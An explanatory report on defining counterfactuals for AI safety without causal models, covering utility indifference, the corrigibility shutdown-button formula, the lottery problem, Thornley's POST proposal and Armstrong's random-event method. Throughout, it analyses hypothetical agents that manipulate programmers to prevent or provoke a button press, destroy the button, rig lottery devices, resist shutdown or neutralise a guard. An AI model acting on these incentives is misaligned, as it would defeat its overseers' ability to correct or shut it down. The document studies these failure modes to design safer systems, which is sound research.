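# Defining counterfactuals for AI systems without causal models: conditioning on random events and other proposals

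## Counterfactuals, conditioning and interventions

A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen, or would have happened, if some event had gone differently. For example, if the bridge had closed, the lorry would have taken the ferry. Several proposals for making artificial intelligence (AI) safe use counterfactuals by requiring a system to act on, or answer questions about, a situation that will probably not arise, such as its off-switch failing or nobody reading its answer. To build such a system, a designer has to specify how to calculate what would happen in that situation.

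The standard way to calculate a counterfactual comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and requires a causal model, a graph or set of equations that specifies which variables determine which others. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and a few other researchers have tried to define counterfactuals without one. Their best-known proposal makes the outcome depend on a random event that the AI cannot influence, then conditions on that event using ordinary probability theory. Researchers still disagree about whether this avoids causal models or implicitly relies on one.

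### What "if things had been different" leaves open

The event supposed in a counterfactual may have actually happened, despite the name. For example, a doctor might argue that Jones swallowed arsenic by saying that if he had, he would show exactly the symptoms he shows now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives this example and two others, which show that the word "if" determines little about a conditional's meaning.

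In one example from Quine, we can say that if Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb, or we can say that he would have used catapults. The first sounds right in a conversation about Caesar's brutality, and the second in a conversation about his weapons. The speaker chooses which facts about the real Caesar to keep, and nothing in the sentence determines that choice.

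In the other example, a thrill-seeking friend who is not suicidal sits on the edge of a high roof and then steps safely away. If the friend had jumped, the fall would have been fatal. But it also seems true that if the friend had jumped, there would have been a net below, because this friend would never jump without one. The fatal reading keeps the past as it was and changes only the jump. The reading with the net "backtracks" from the jump to what must have happened earlier for the friend to jump at all.

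An AI that must plan as if its off-switch will fail could interpret that assumption in two ways. It could change only the switch and keep everything else as it is. Or it could infer what sort of world contains broken off-switches, perhaps one with an earthquake or a saboteur, and plan for that world instead. The designer almost certainly wants the first interpretation, but needs a definition of the counterfactual that produces it.

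### Probability, utility and policy

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Conditioning on an event B means throwing out every outcome in which B does not happen and scaling up the rest until they add up to 1 again. For any other event A,

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

The formula is undefined when P(B) is zero, which is also a practical worry. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) warns that an AI may end up dividing zero by zero if it discovers mid-calculation that its chosen event is impossible.

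A utility function gives each possible outcome a score. Expected utility is the average score, with each outcome weighted by its probability, so a 10% chance of 50 and a 90% chance of nothing come to 5. Much of the theory of AI safety assumes an agent that picks whichever action has the highest expected utility. (Philosophers disagree about which probabilities belong in that average when an action is itself evidence about the world.)

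A policy is a rule for what an agent does after each possible history, the list of everything the agent has observed and done so far. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), a policy can assign probabilities to actions instead of picking one. The policy and the workings of the world together determine how likely each future is. So the probability of an event usually depends on the policy, and an agent that benefits from an event will tend to choose a policy that makes it likely.

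### Seeing and doing

Take a hundred days of weather and a barometer that never errs.

| Air pressure and needle | Days | Days with a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | 20 | 15 |
| Both normal | 80 | 5 |

Someone who sees a low needle can condition on it. Of the 20 days with a low needle, 15 had storms, so the chance of a storm is 75%. Now suppose the same person opens the case on a randomly chosen day and bends the needle down. This doesn't change the air pressure, so the chance of a storm is still the ordinary 20%.

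Bending the needle is an intervention because it sets a variable from outside and cuts the variable's links to its usual causes. Pearl marks interventions with a "do". In this example, P(storm | needle low) is 75%, while P(storm | do(needle low)) is 20%. *ML beyond Curve Fitting*, an introduction to Pearl's methods, gives the same example using an espresso machine's pressure gauge.

Conditioning and intervening sometimes give the same answer, and it matters a good deal when they do. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) gives an example where they differ. Half of a hypothetical population exercises and never becomes overweight or develops heart disease. Of those who do not exercise, a third become overweight and a third, independently, develop heart disease. The overall risk of heart disease is therefore 1/6. Conditioning on being overweight raises the risk to 1/3,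 because everyone who is overweight is a non-exerciser. Intervening to make everyone overweight leaves it at 1/6, because weight has no effect on heart disease in this model.

They then reverse an arrow, so that weight affects exercise. In this second population, a third of people are overweight by pure chance, half of those take up exercise, and nobody else does. Conditioning on being overweight and intervening to make someone overweight both give 1/6, because weight no longer has a cause that also affects the heart by another route. Observing someone's weight therefore gives the same prediction about their heart as setting it would.

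In a randomised trial, a coin toss can decide who gets a treatment. Hardt and Recht point out that only chance has then influenced the assignment, so plain conditional probabilities give the effect of the treatment. The hope of doing without a causal model rests largely on the same fact, because conditioning on something that behaves like a coin toss should give the same result as an intervention.

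### Pearl's three steps

An intervention is enough to answer a question about a population or the future, but answering a question about one particular occasion also requires using what happened on that occasion. Pearl's procedure for this has three steps, abduction, action and prediction, which Hardt and Recht explain using the example of a drive to work.

Every morning a commuter tosses a coin to choose between route 0 and route 1. On half of all days, traffic is bad and both routes jam. On the other days, each route independently has a 50% chance of an accident and jams only if it has one. Today the commuter took route 1 and sat in a jam. Would route 0 have been clear?

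Abduction means inferring the hidden variables from what the commuter saw. The jam rules out a good day with no accident on route 1. Three equally likely combinations remain, and only one of them is a good day, so the chance of a good day falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Action means changing the variable in question, here by setting the route to 0. Prediction means running the changed model forward with the updated hidden variables. Route 0 is clear if the day was good (1/3) and route 0 had no accident (1/2), so the chance that it is clear is 1/6. Intervening without the abduction step would give 1/4.

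For every variable, the procedure requires an equation that gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and a random "noise" term, along with the probabilities of the noise. A causal graph is not enough, even with a complete set of experiments. Hardt and Recht note that two models can share a graph and behave identically under every intervention but still give different counterfactual answers.

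Suppose that half of patients recover with a pill and half recover without it. The pill might cure half of them and prevent the other half from recovering. Or it might cure a quarter, prevent a quarter from recovering and make no difference to the rest, half of whom recover anyway. No trial could distinguish these cases, because the recovery rates are the same in both. But for a patient who took the pill and recovered, the chance that they would have recovered without it is zero in the first case and one half in the second.

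### Three uses in AI safety

The oldest use is an off-switch that the AI has no reason to disable. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent that acts once, sees whether its programmers press a shutdown button, then acts again. The agent gets its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed utility for shutting down if somebody does. The paper proves that the agent has a reason to prevent the press if the fixed utility is too low, and to cause it if the fixed utility is too high.

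Suppose normal operation has utility 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the shutdown button. By manipulating people, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but manipulation reduces its utility by 1 if it ends up still running. If shutdown has utility 0, honesty has an expected utility of 5 and preventing the press has 8.1. If shutdown has utility 20, honesty has 15 and provoking the press has 18.9, so the agent might deliberately do something alarming to make the programmers press the button. If shutdown also has utility 10, honesty has 10 and both kinds of manipulation have less.

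That payoff of 10 is a counterfactual quantity: what the agent would have got if nobody had pressed the button. The designer can simply write it down in a toy example, but somebody has to define it for a real system. The general approach, called utility indifference, is to adjust an agent's utility function so that the agent gains nothing by making a chosen event more or less likely. This covers only part of what people want from an off-switch, because an agent that is merely indifferent has no motive to mend anything. Soares and colleagues would also like the agent to repair a broken button, and Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls for an AI that wants to keep the switch in working order.

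A related use is to make an AI act as if some event will not happen. In his 2010 report, Armstrong describes a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of treachery. An ordinary AI with treacherous plans would first neutralize the guard or the explosives. Armstrong wanted an AI that cares equally about worlds where the explosives go off and worlds where they don't. If it turned on people, it would leave the explosives alone, because a plan without that step would be simpler and more likely to succeed.

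Armstrong and O'Rourke use the term "effective disbelief" for the general goal of acting as if an event were impossible while still assigning it its true probability. In their example, an agent receives the same reward whenever a coin lands heads, whatever it does. Bets affect its reward only when the coin lands tails, so it will bet on tails at any odds, just as an agent certain of tails would. The proof that the two agents behave alike assumes that neither can influence the coin.

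The remaining use is for a predictor whose forecast could change the outcome it predicts. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) simulates investors and customers reacting to published profit forecasts, so that a company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company on course for a profit of 6 gets a forecast of 6, its profit is 7.8. For that company, the only published forecast that would come true is 10.5. A user who wants to know what the profit would have been if nobody had read the forecast needs the answer 6. Safety is another reason to prefer that answer, because a system rewarded for published forecasts that come true may start to choose them for their effects on readers.

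### Why avoid a causal model

Someone has to supply the graph, because the data alone don't determine it. Pearl argues in *Causal inference in statistics* that causal questions require knowledge of the process that generated the data, and that neither the data nor the underlying probabilities can replace that knowledge. For example, the hundred days of weather above would fit equally well a world in which needles cause storms. There is also no settled account of what makes a causal model a fitting description of a situation, which is the question McDonald addresses in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*.

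A designer may not be able to take the causal graph from the AI itself. The AI has presumably learned a good deal about what causes what, but that knowledge may be spread over billions of parameters that nobody can read, and computing do(switch fails) requires finding the switch among them. Armstrong's aim from the start was to control systems whose internal workings people do not understand. His 2010 scheme is for an AI whose utility function is too complicated to follow, and his later methods with O'Rourke need only simple changes to a reward that may itself be opaque. *A counterfactual and hypothetical note on AI safety design* describes the wider strategy of replacing problems like defining human happiness with easier ones like defining counterfactuals. This strategy loses much of its benefit if defining a counterfactual requires a full causal model of the AI's world.

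People also disagree about which way a causal arrow points. *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* considers whether the voltage across a resistor causes the current or the current causes the voltage. Both models can match every meter reading, but they differ on what would happen if the current were zero, because the voltage would stay up in one and drop in the other. The direction can also be unclear in human affairs, since a brawl can result from gang membership or be the initiation into it.

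A designer who assumes that the AI cannot influence a random event is still relying on causal knowledge, though much less than a full causal model would require.

### The proposals and their names

The main proposals are these:

- Direct conditioning restricts the AI's probabilities to the cases where the event of interest happens, even if the AI can affect that event.
- The random-event method, from Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, makes the outcome depend on a random event beyond the AI's influence and conditions on that event instead.
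- The default-policy method asks whether the event would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed policy all along.
- The corrected-probability method, from Armstrong's later post *Translation "counterfactual"*, lets the AI change how likely a button press is but adjusts which reward follows, so that the overall odds of each reward stay put.
- Nearest-world and nearest-model methods alter the known facts, or the model behind them, as little as the counterfactual requires.
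- Explicit causal designs accept the need for a model and edit it on purpose: Koen Holtman, commenting on *Counterfactual control incentives*, describes planning in a world whose mechanics differ from the real one's, and *Stop button: towards a causal solution* trains an agent on a model in which people either object or do not, whatever the agent does.

The literature uses the labels "causal" and "evidential" inconsistently. Usually, a "causal" counterfactual is one of Pearl's interventions and an "evidential" one is ordinary conditioning. In *Translation "counterfactual"*, however, the "causal" version is a form of the random-event method, in which a rare outside event forces the button down or holds it up. The "evidential" version there is an AI that behaves as if the chance of a press were still 1/2 after its own action has raised it to 3/4, which is not conditioning on the press. Armstrong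 and O'Rourke also use "causal counterfactual" for the random-event method.

Even the word "counterfactual" has caused confusion. When Armstrong posted the 2015 proposal, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, both AI safety researchers, took it for a version of causal decision theory, the view that an agent should choose the action that would have the best results if taken. Soares had in mind an agent working out what would follow from each of its possible choices. Armstrong replied that the method was for other events, possibly in the past, that could have turned out differently. To avoid confusion, this report uses "direct conditioning" and "random-event method" in place of Armstrong's labels from here on, and always uses "intervention" to mean Pearl's do.

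## Conditioning directly on the event of interest

Direct conditioning is the simplest way to work out what would happen if nobody pressed an AI's off-switch. It restricts the AI's own probabilities to the futures in which nobody presses it. The method needs no causal graph, only a probability distribution over futures and a test for whether the event happened in a given future. An agent that maximises expected utility already has the distribution, and the test can be as simple as looking for a shutdown command in a log. If the AI can generate sample futures, a designer can estimate the answer by counting outcomes among the samples in which nobody presses the switch, without knowing how the AI generated them.

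Direct conditioning also agrees with an intervention when the outcome has no influence on the event and nothing that influences the event affects the outcome by another route, as in the population whose weight was pure chance. In *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, Armstrong notes that he had assumed this definition, standard conditioning, in an earlier proposal to give an agent the reward it would have got if things had been different.

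### The formula for an indifferent agent

Soares and colleagues use direct conditioning to build an agent that is indifferent to its off-switch. In their two-action model, *a* is the agent's first action, *u* is its utility function in normal operation, and *v* is a utility function that rewards a safe shutdown. The agent has a reason to cause or prevent a press of the switch unless being pressed and not being pressed are worth the same to it. Making them equal at the start isn't enough, because an agent that later wins a lottery would then have a lot to lose from being shut down.

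Their solution is a correction term, f(a), which depends on the agent's action:

U = u, if nobody presses the button

U = v + f(a), if somebody does

f(a) = E[u | not pressed; a] − E[v | pressed; a]

Here E[u | not pressed; a] is the average of u over the futures without a press, using the probabilities that hold if the agent takes action a. This first part of f(a) compensates the agent for what it would have expected without the press. The second part subtracts what the agent expects to get from shutting down, so that it doesn't receive both. An agent that acts many times needs a new correction for every partial history.

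The definition isn't circular, even though f(a) depends on what the agent does after a press, which depends on U, which contains f(a). f(a) is the same number whatever the agent does after the press, so it can't change which second action is best. The agent will do whatever v ranks highest, which is to shut down. A designer can work that out first and then calculate f(a).

The agent's expected utility then follows in three steps:

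1. If nobody presses, U is just u, so its average is E[u | not pressed; a].
2. If somebody presses, the average of U is E[v | pressed; a] + f(a). The two v terms cancel, which again leaves E[u | not pressed; a].
3. The overall average weights these two cases by their probabilities. Both cases have the same value and the probabilities add up to 1, so E[U; a] = E[u | not pressed; a].

The probability of a press no longer affects the agent's first action. The agent chooses that action exactly as if it maximised u and were certain that nobody would press the button, which is a case of effective disbelief. Take the earlier agent, for which normal operation was worth 10 and manipulating people reduced utility by 1. Honesty now scores 10 and both kinds of manipulation score 9, whatever utility the designer assigned to shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* emphasises that these results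 follow directly from maximising expected utility.

The same cancellation causes a problem because it also removes v from the agent's first decision. Suppose the agent is writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop safely on a shutdown command would lower u by 0.01, and leaving this out would lower v by 1,000 if a shutdown came. The agent leaves it out because its correction term then rises by 1,000.01, which offsets the loss in v and adds the 0.01 it kept in u. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in u and however large the loss in v. They consider it harder to fix than the lottery problem because the method works by compensating the agent for a shutdown.

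### The lottery problem

The agent maximises E[u | not pressed; a], and it can influence which futures contain a press. Suppose it has £100 and u is the money it holds at the end. The programmers have a 10% chance of pressing the button, whatever the agent does. A lottery ticket costs £1 and has a one in ten million chance of winning £1 million, so on average it pays back 10p. For another £9, the agent can build a device that checks the draw and presses the button unless the ticket has won.

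| Plan | Chance of no press | Average money, all cases | Average money given no press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 90% | £100 | £100 |
| Buy a ticket | 90% | £99.10 | £99.10 |
| Buy a ticket and build the device | 0.000009% | £90.10 | £1,000,090 |

The agent chooses by the last column, so it buys the ticket and builds the device. It estimates its chances correctly, and expects to lose the draw and the device to press the button a moment later. But the press changes its utility to v + f(a), and f(a) includes a bonus of £1,000,090, the average in the futures without a press, so a losing agent gets the same utility as a winning one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the paper, calls this an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's novels.

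An investment firm can produce the same illusion by closing every fund that loses money and advertising the average return of those still open.

Soares and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the toss scores 5. Building a tiny arm that presses the button on tails scores 10, because the button then stays up only if the coin lands heads. Conversely, if an arm already exists that presses the button on heads, the agent has a reason to remove it. This is more worrying when people control the button, because if the programmers are likely to shut the agent down after an event it regards as very good news, it has a reason to change the programmers.

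An ordinary off-switch may already separate good futures from bad ones without any device, because programmers press it when things go wrong. Suppose a safe plan is worth 10. A risky plan is worth 20 half the time, and the other half it starts a fire worth −100 and the programmers always press the button. The risky plan's true average is −40. But an agent that assumes the button isn't pressed values the plan at 20, so it prefers the risky plan and ignores the disasters that people would notice and respond to.

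A commenter raised this objection in 2010, before the formula appeared, when Armstrong was discussing his own version of utility indifference online. The commenter imagined being indifferent to dying and playing a lottery with a 99% chance of losing 1 and a 1% chance of winning 99. The lottery is worth nothing on average, but with a commitment to die after a loss, it is worth 99 to an indifferent player. The commitment has to come first, the commenter added, since a player who has already lost gains nothing by dying. An indifferent agent that can modify itself therefore has a reason to remove its own indifference before the draw. Armstrong replied that in his 2010 report, a random event in the detonator determines whether the explosives go off, and this happens only after the lottery is lost. The commenter withdrew the objection. The formula in the later paper doesn't include such an event,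 so Armstrong's reply doesn't apply to it.

Conditioning fails here for the same reason that it implied a net under the thrill-seeker's roof. Once the device exists, an unpressed button is excellent evidence of a winning ticket, so conditioning on no press changes the probable result of the draw as well as the state of the button. In the ordinary counterfactual, an agent that has just lost would still have a losing ticket, along with £90, if the device had jammed. Soares and colleagues noticed a resemblance to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good it would be to learn that they had been taken. They suggested that counterfactual reasoning might replace the conditioning, but left this for later work. It would require solving the problem that conditioning was supposed to avoid.

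### Ignoring one channel

Conditioning on no press assumes a single state of the button. The button could instead be either up or down, with realistic probabilities, and the agent could ignore only its own effect on those probabilities. Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah give a formula for this in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. In one of their examples, an AI receives a reward signal from a computer program, and they want it to seek reward while ignoring whatever it could gain by rewriting the program.

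For an off-switch, let b stand for the state of the button, pressed or not. The agent may choose at random among several actions, and this mixture gives each state of the button some probability P(b). The score of an action a is then

score(a) = Σ P(b) × E[u | a, b], summed over both states of the button,

where u now covers what the agent gets in both states. The probabilities P(b) stay the same whichever action is being scored, so an action earns no credit for changing them. But they can't be arbitrary either. They have to be the probabilities that the agent's own mixture produces. A mixture is optimal only if no other choice scores better against the button probabilities that the mixture itself brings about. This is a fixed-point condition, and Kakutani's theorem, which John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria, guarantees that at least one such mixture exists.

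Taylor and Olah illustrate the condition with a game in which an AI has four actions. The AI's goal is paperclips if the button stays up and a prompt shutdown if the button goes down.

| Action | Does it lead to a press? | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| 2. Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| 3. Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
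| 4. Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is optimal. If the AI always shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and it would do better to make 10 paperclips with the button up. If it always makes 10 paperclips, somebody presses the button, and it would do better to shut down at once with the button down. Action 2 is worse than action 1 because both need the button down, and action 4 is worse than action 3 because both need it up.

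Let p be the probability of a press. The four actions score 10p, 5p, 10(1 − p) and 9(1 − p). When p is 1/2, actions 1 and 3 both score 5, action 2 scores 2.5 and action 4 scores 4.5. Action 3 always leads to a press and action 1 never does, so choosing each of them half the time makes p equal 1/2 and is the only optimal mixture.

The AI never touches the button, as the designers wanted, but it also shuts itself down for no reason half the time. The result is worse in a longer version of the game, where the AI can make one paperclip on each of ten steps and the humans press the button once it has made eight. Its utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and the number of steps it spends switched off if somebody does. One optimal policy is to make seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, then shut down. Another is to make seven half the time and ten the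 other half, so the AI keeps working for two steps after the humans have pressed the button. Taylor looked for a rule that would prevent this and that the AI would have no reason to abandon, but did not find one.

The formula also has a gap that is easy to miss in the toy game. Action 3 always leads to a press, so "action 3 without a press" has probability zero and conditioning on it is undefined. The table simply assigns it a value of 10. In a real system, somebody would have to specify what would have happened if the AI had made its paperclips and the humans had not pressed the button, so the formula needs a counterfactual as an input.

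Armstrong's *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* avoids the fixed point by taking the button's probabilities from a separate policy, fixed in advance, and having the agent optimise its actions against them. He remarks that this looks like cutting the link from the action to the button in a causal graph, which makes it close to one of Pearl's interventions. Taylor objected in the comments that the fixed probabilities may have nothing to do with what the AI actually does. If the separate policy is to act at random, humans may never have a reason to press the button. The AI will then be confident that the button won't be pressed and won't devote any resources to checking it, even if its real behaviour makes a press likely.

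One suggested fix is to update the probabilities on everything the AI has done so far, but not on the action it is considering now. Taylor worried that the AI might then prefer to rewrite itself early on to lock in the button probabilities it started with.

A comment on Armstrong's note three years later pointed out that the lottery problem still defeats this variant. Suppose the fixed probabilities for the £100 agent are 90% for no press and 10% for a press. Doing nothing scores £100, while the ticket and device score about £900,090 (90% of £1,000,090 plus 10% of £90). The agent can't gain by changing the button's probabilities, but it can still make an unpressed button evidence that it won the lottery.

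The fixed point doesn't help much. If the agent always ran the lottery scheme, a press would be almost certain, and the scheme would then score only about £90, which is worse than doing nothing. If the agent always did nothing, the scheme would be better by a factor of 9,000. The two options score the same when the chance of no press is about one in 100,000, which requires the agent to run the scheme about 99,999 times out of 100,000.

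### Comparing options at each possible shutdown time

A recent proposal extends direct conditioning from one event to a series of events. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) wants to train agents to have preferences only between futures in which shutdown comes at the same time, a condition called POST ("Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories"). Such an agent may prefer making three paperclips before a Tuesday shutdown to making two, but it has no preference between either of these and any future in which shutdown comes on Wednesday.

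He argues that a competent agent like this won't pay to change when its shutdown comes. Someone who likes all the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel equally well, he points out, won't slip the server a dollar to bias the spin. With some further assumptions, he derives a rule for choosing between options:

score(X) = Σ E[u | shutdown at time t; X], summed over the possible shutdown times t.

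An ordinary expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of shutdown at time t, given X. Thornley's agent leaves those probabilities out, so it compares options separately for each shutdown time and then adds up the results. The formula for the indifferent agent conditions only on there being no press at all.

He illustrates what this achieves with an agent that cares only about paperclips and can either allow a shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of resources resisting it.

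| Option | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

Resisting yields more paperclips on average because it makes a late shutdown likely. But allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting whether shutdown comes early or late, so Thornley's agent allows it. Since resistance nearly always uses some resources, Thornley expects the agent to allow shutdown in nearly every real case.

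Thornley gives several reasons to prefer this to other approaches. He thinks POST should be easier to train into an agent than human values or a reliable dislike of resisting shutdown, because it is a simple condition that rules out very little. The agent can also keep accurate beliefs about the button. Making it falsely believe that shutdown is impossible would be risky, because it might discover the truth or distort its other beliefs to fit. Finally, the agent can plan sensibly for early shutdown, because a designer can scale the utilities for different shutdown times to make it act as if those times had whatever fixed probabilities the designer chooses. Armstrong's agents act as if shutdown will never come, so they will make long-term investments even when they are almost certain to be shut down before the investments pay off.

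The agent will still ignore the risk that its actions provoke a shutdown. In another of Thornley's examples, it can earn $1 by working or steal $2. Either way, it earns a further $100 if it is still running afterwards. Stealing makes an early shutdown 99% likely, and working makes it 1% likely. The agent steals because stealing brings in more whether the shutdown is early ($2 rather than $1) or late ($102 rather than $101). Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, which is a reasonable answer if the harm from the first theft is tolerable.

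In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) compares this reasoning to a bad argument for tax evasion: whether or not you are going to jail, you would rather not have paid your taxes, so you shouldn't pay them. The argument ignores that paying keeps you out of jail. Thorstad applies the point to small grid-world games in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins and to be neutral about how long they ran. In one grid, an agent has two steps, or five if it first steps on a button that delays its shutdown. A neutral agent takes the longer run only half the time, however many more coins it could collect that way, so the loss of performance has no upper limit.

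Thornley had anticipated the comparison. The tax dodger would rather pay and stay free than not pay and go to jail, so following the argument leads them to an outcome they themselves consider worse. An agent without preferences between early and late shutdowns isn't making that mistake. This answers the charge of irrationality but not Thorstad's complaint about coins, because the users do have such preferences. Any agent that doesn't care how long it runs will give up some useful work.

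Direct conditioning can lead the agent to resist shutdown here too, because the time of shutdown can be evidence about other things. Suppose the agent would learn from resisting and surviving that it is powerful enough to make ten more paperclips, when it would otherwise expect to make two. Allowing shutdown still scores 1 plus 3, but resisting now scores 0 plus 10, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent should make the feeblest attempt it can. In his numerical example, this attempt raises its chance of surviving from 10% to 10.01%.

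He also concedes that the agent will sometimes make its shutdown depend on the news it receives, as in the lottery problem. In his example, the agent sees the result of a coin toss at the first step and earns $2 over the first two steps either way. If the coin lands on the bad side, the agent earns nothing more and is shut down late. If it lands on the good side, the agent has an 80% chance of being shut down early, and otherwise earns another $3 before a late shutdown. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown only on the good side, cutting the chance of early shutdown there from 80% to 20%. Average earnings before an early shutdown are $2 with or without the robot. But with the robot, a late shutdown is stronger evidence that the coin landed on the good side, which raises average earnings before a late shutdown from $2.50 to $3.33, so the agent builds the robot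 if it is free.

Thornley's first defence is that robots cost money. If this one costs $1, the score falls from about $5.33 to $3.33, below the $4.50 for leaving things alone. That works because the stakes are small, but they are much larger for the £100 agent. If an early shutdown means one straight after the draw, doing nothing scores £100 for an early shutdown plus £100 for a late one, while the ticket and device score about £90 plus £1,000,090. The device would have to cost nearly £500,000, half the jackpot, to put the agent off.

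His other defences are stronger. The agent has to bind itself before the news arrives, because afterwards it won't give up anything to change its shutdown time, so designers can try to make such commitments difficult. They would have to stop it from leaving a short script running, since that could be enough to bind it. The agent will also use whichever available method takes the fewest resources, and people will probably be able to see that method. If the commitment takes few resources and is hidden, Thornley expects the agent mostly to commit to shutting itself down on anything but the best possible news. Such an agent would buy a ticket and then almost certainly switch itself off, which would make it useless but not very dangerous.

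That last defence assumes that the agent can reach its own off-switch. Soares and colleagues considered an agent that can't. It could still get the switch pressed after bad news by committing in advance to do something destructive enough to make the programmers press it.

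## Conditioning on a random event the AI cannot influence

An agent that conditions on its button staying up can exploit the lottery scheme because it can decide which futures contain a press. Armstrong's original version of utility indifference avoids this by making the outcome depend on chance as well as on the button. The agent can't influence the event that its utility function makes it ignore, even if it can influence the button.

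### The detonator and the quantum measurement

In Armstrong's 2010 scheme, the guard's detonator starts a quantum measurement, X, which gives 1 or 0. The explosives go off if X = 1, which is nearly certain, but not if X = 0. The designer adjusts the AI's utility function u so that the AI values the two results equally.

The adjustment starts by sorting possible worlds by their history up to the measurement. Let E be the set of worlds that share one such history, including everything the AI has done and every lottery it has won or lost. E splits into E1, the worlds where X = 1, and E0, the worlds where X = 0. U(E1) and U(E0) are the average values of u in each part. The adjusted utility function v (not the shutdown utility of the previous section) is:

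v = u, if the measurement never takes place

v = u, in E0

v = u − U(E1) + U(E0), in E1

The size of the adjustment depends on what has happened by the time the guard presses the detonator. Suppose the AI has seized a factory by then, and that this is worth 100 to it if the explosives fail and nothing if they go off. The adjustment adds 100 to the value of the worlds where they go off. If the AI has only seized a warehouse worth 30, the adjustment adds 30.

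The proof of indifference is short. The correction is the same number throughout E1, so it moves the average there from U(E1) to U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0), which is U(E0). In E0, v equals u, so the average is also U(E0). If p is the probability that X = 1, the average over the whole of E is

p × U(E0) + (1 − p) × U(E0) = U(E0),

and p has dropped out. Nothing the AI learns before the measurement can upset this, because the worlds in E1 and E0 look identical until then. Any piece of news rules out all of E or none of it.

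Armstrong chose a quantum measurement over an ordinary coin toss for two reasons. The probability of the measurement's outcome stays fixed, whereas a probability that reflects only ignorance will change as the AI learns more. Using a quantum measurement also avoids the division of zero by zero that would arise if the AI worked out in advance that X = 0 was impossible. He thought a coin toss in a chaotic environment might do as a second choice.

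The AI doesn't have to start by distinguishing every history. X is independent of everything before it, so the mix of histories is the same whether X is 1 or 0. A correction worked out for a broad group of histories is therefore right on average, and the AI can refine it later. For any group of worlds they can recognise, people can also check that the average of v is the same for both values of X.

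The scheme requires access to the utility function. In *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, the online discussion of Armstrong's idea, one commenter argued that anyone who could inspect the function well enough to adjust it could check whether it ranked good outcomes above bad ones. Armstrong replied that knowing what a function is and knowing what it will lead to are very different, and that his adjustment is much simpler than the function it adjusts. This is a fair answer for an AI with an explicit utility function in its code, but it is less helpful if, as the commenter suspected, the AI's preferences are spread across the whole system.

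Another commenter pointed out that a designer could get the same behaviour by changing the AI's beliefs, setting the probability of X = 1 to zero and scaling up the other probabilities. Armstrong preferred to change the utilities, because an AI that discovered the change to its beliefs would still prefer X = 0 to X = 1 and so might try to repair them.

The same commenter doubted that the detonator would help much, because an AI that acts as if the explosives will fail would still have to account for the guard's other options, such as phoning the power plant. It would therefore seem cooperative until it was strong enough to win any conflict. Armstrong agreed that explosives weren't the best example, but thought the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give people some time.

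He also worried that an AI that rewrites itself would probably keep the adjustment but could defeat its purpose, for example by raising the value of treachery in worlds where the measurement never takes place.

### Why the lottery scheme stops working

Benja Fallenstein, one of Soares's co-authors, worked out what a random event does to the formula for an indifferent agent. Suppose the shutdown signal travels down a wire that very occasionally blocks it. The agent switches to its shutdown utility only if somebody presses the button and the signal gets through. The correction now compares the futures where a press gets through with those where the wire blocks it. Before the press, the agent chooses as if it maximised u using these altered probabilities:

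q = P(no press) × P(· | no press) + P(press) × P(· | press, signal blocked)

The dot stands for any event, and every probability depends on the action under consideration. The formula leaves the probabilities of futures without a press unchanged. It sets the probability of futures in which a press gets through to zero, and scales up the probabilities of futures in which the wire blocks a press to make up the difference.

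Suppose the £100 agent again has its lottery ticket and button-pressing device, and the wire blocks one signal in a million, whatever else happens.

| Plan | Score when conditioning on no press | Score under q |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £100 | £100 |
| Buy a ticket | £99.10 | £99.10 |
| Buy a ticket and build the device | £1,000,090 | £90.10 |

Under q, the device still almost always presses the button, and the agent then considers the futures in which the wire blocks the signal. The ticket has lost in nearly all of those futures too, because the wire is as likely to fail after a loss as after a win. The agent therefore values the scheme at what it would actually earn, and does nothing.

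Fallenstein saw no way to revive the lottery scheme when the random event is independent of everything else, but wasn't sure that this could be proved. It follows from the formula for anything whose outcome is independent of the wire. If L is winning the lottery, independence means that P(L | press, signal blocked) equals P(L | press), so

q(L) = P(no press) × P(L | no press) + P(press) × P(L | press) = P(L).

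The press itself also has the same probability under q as in reality; only the agent's view of the wire is distorted.

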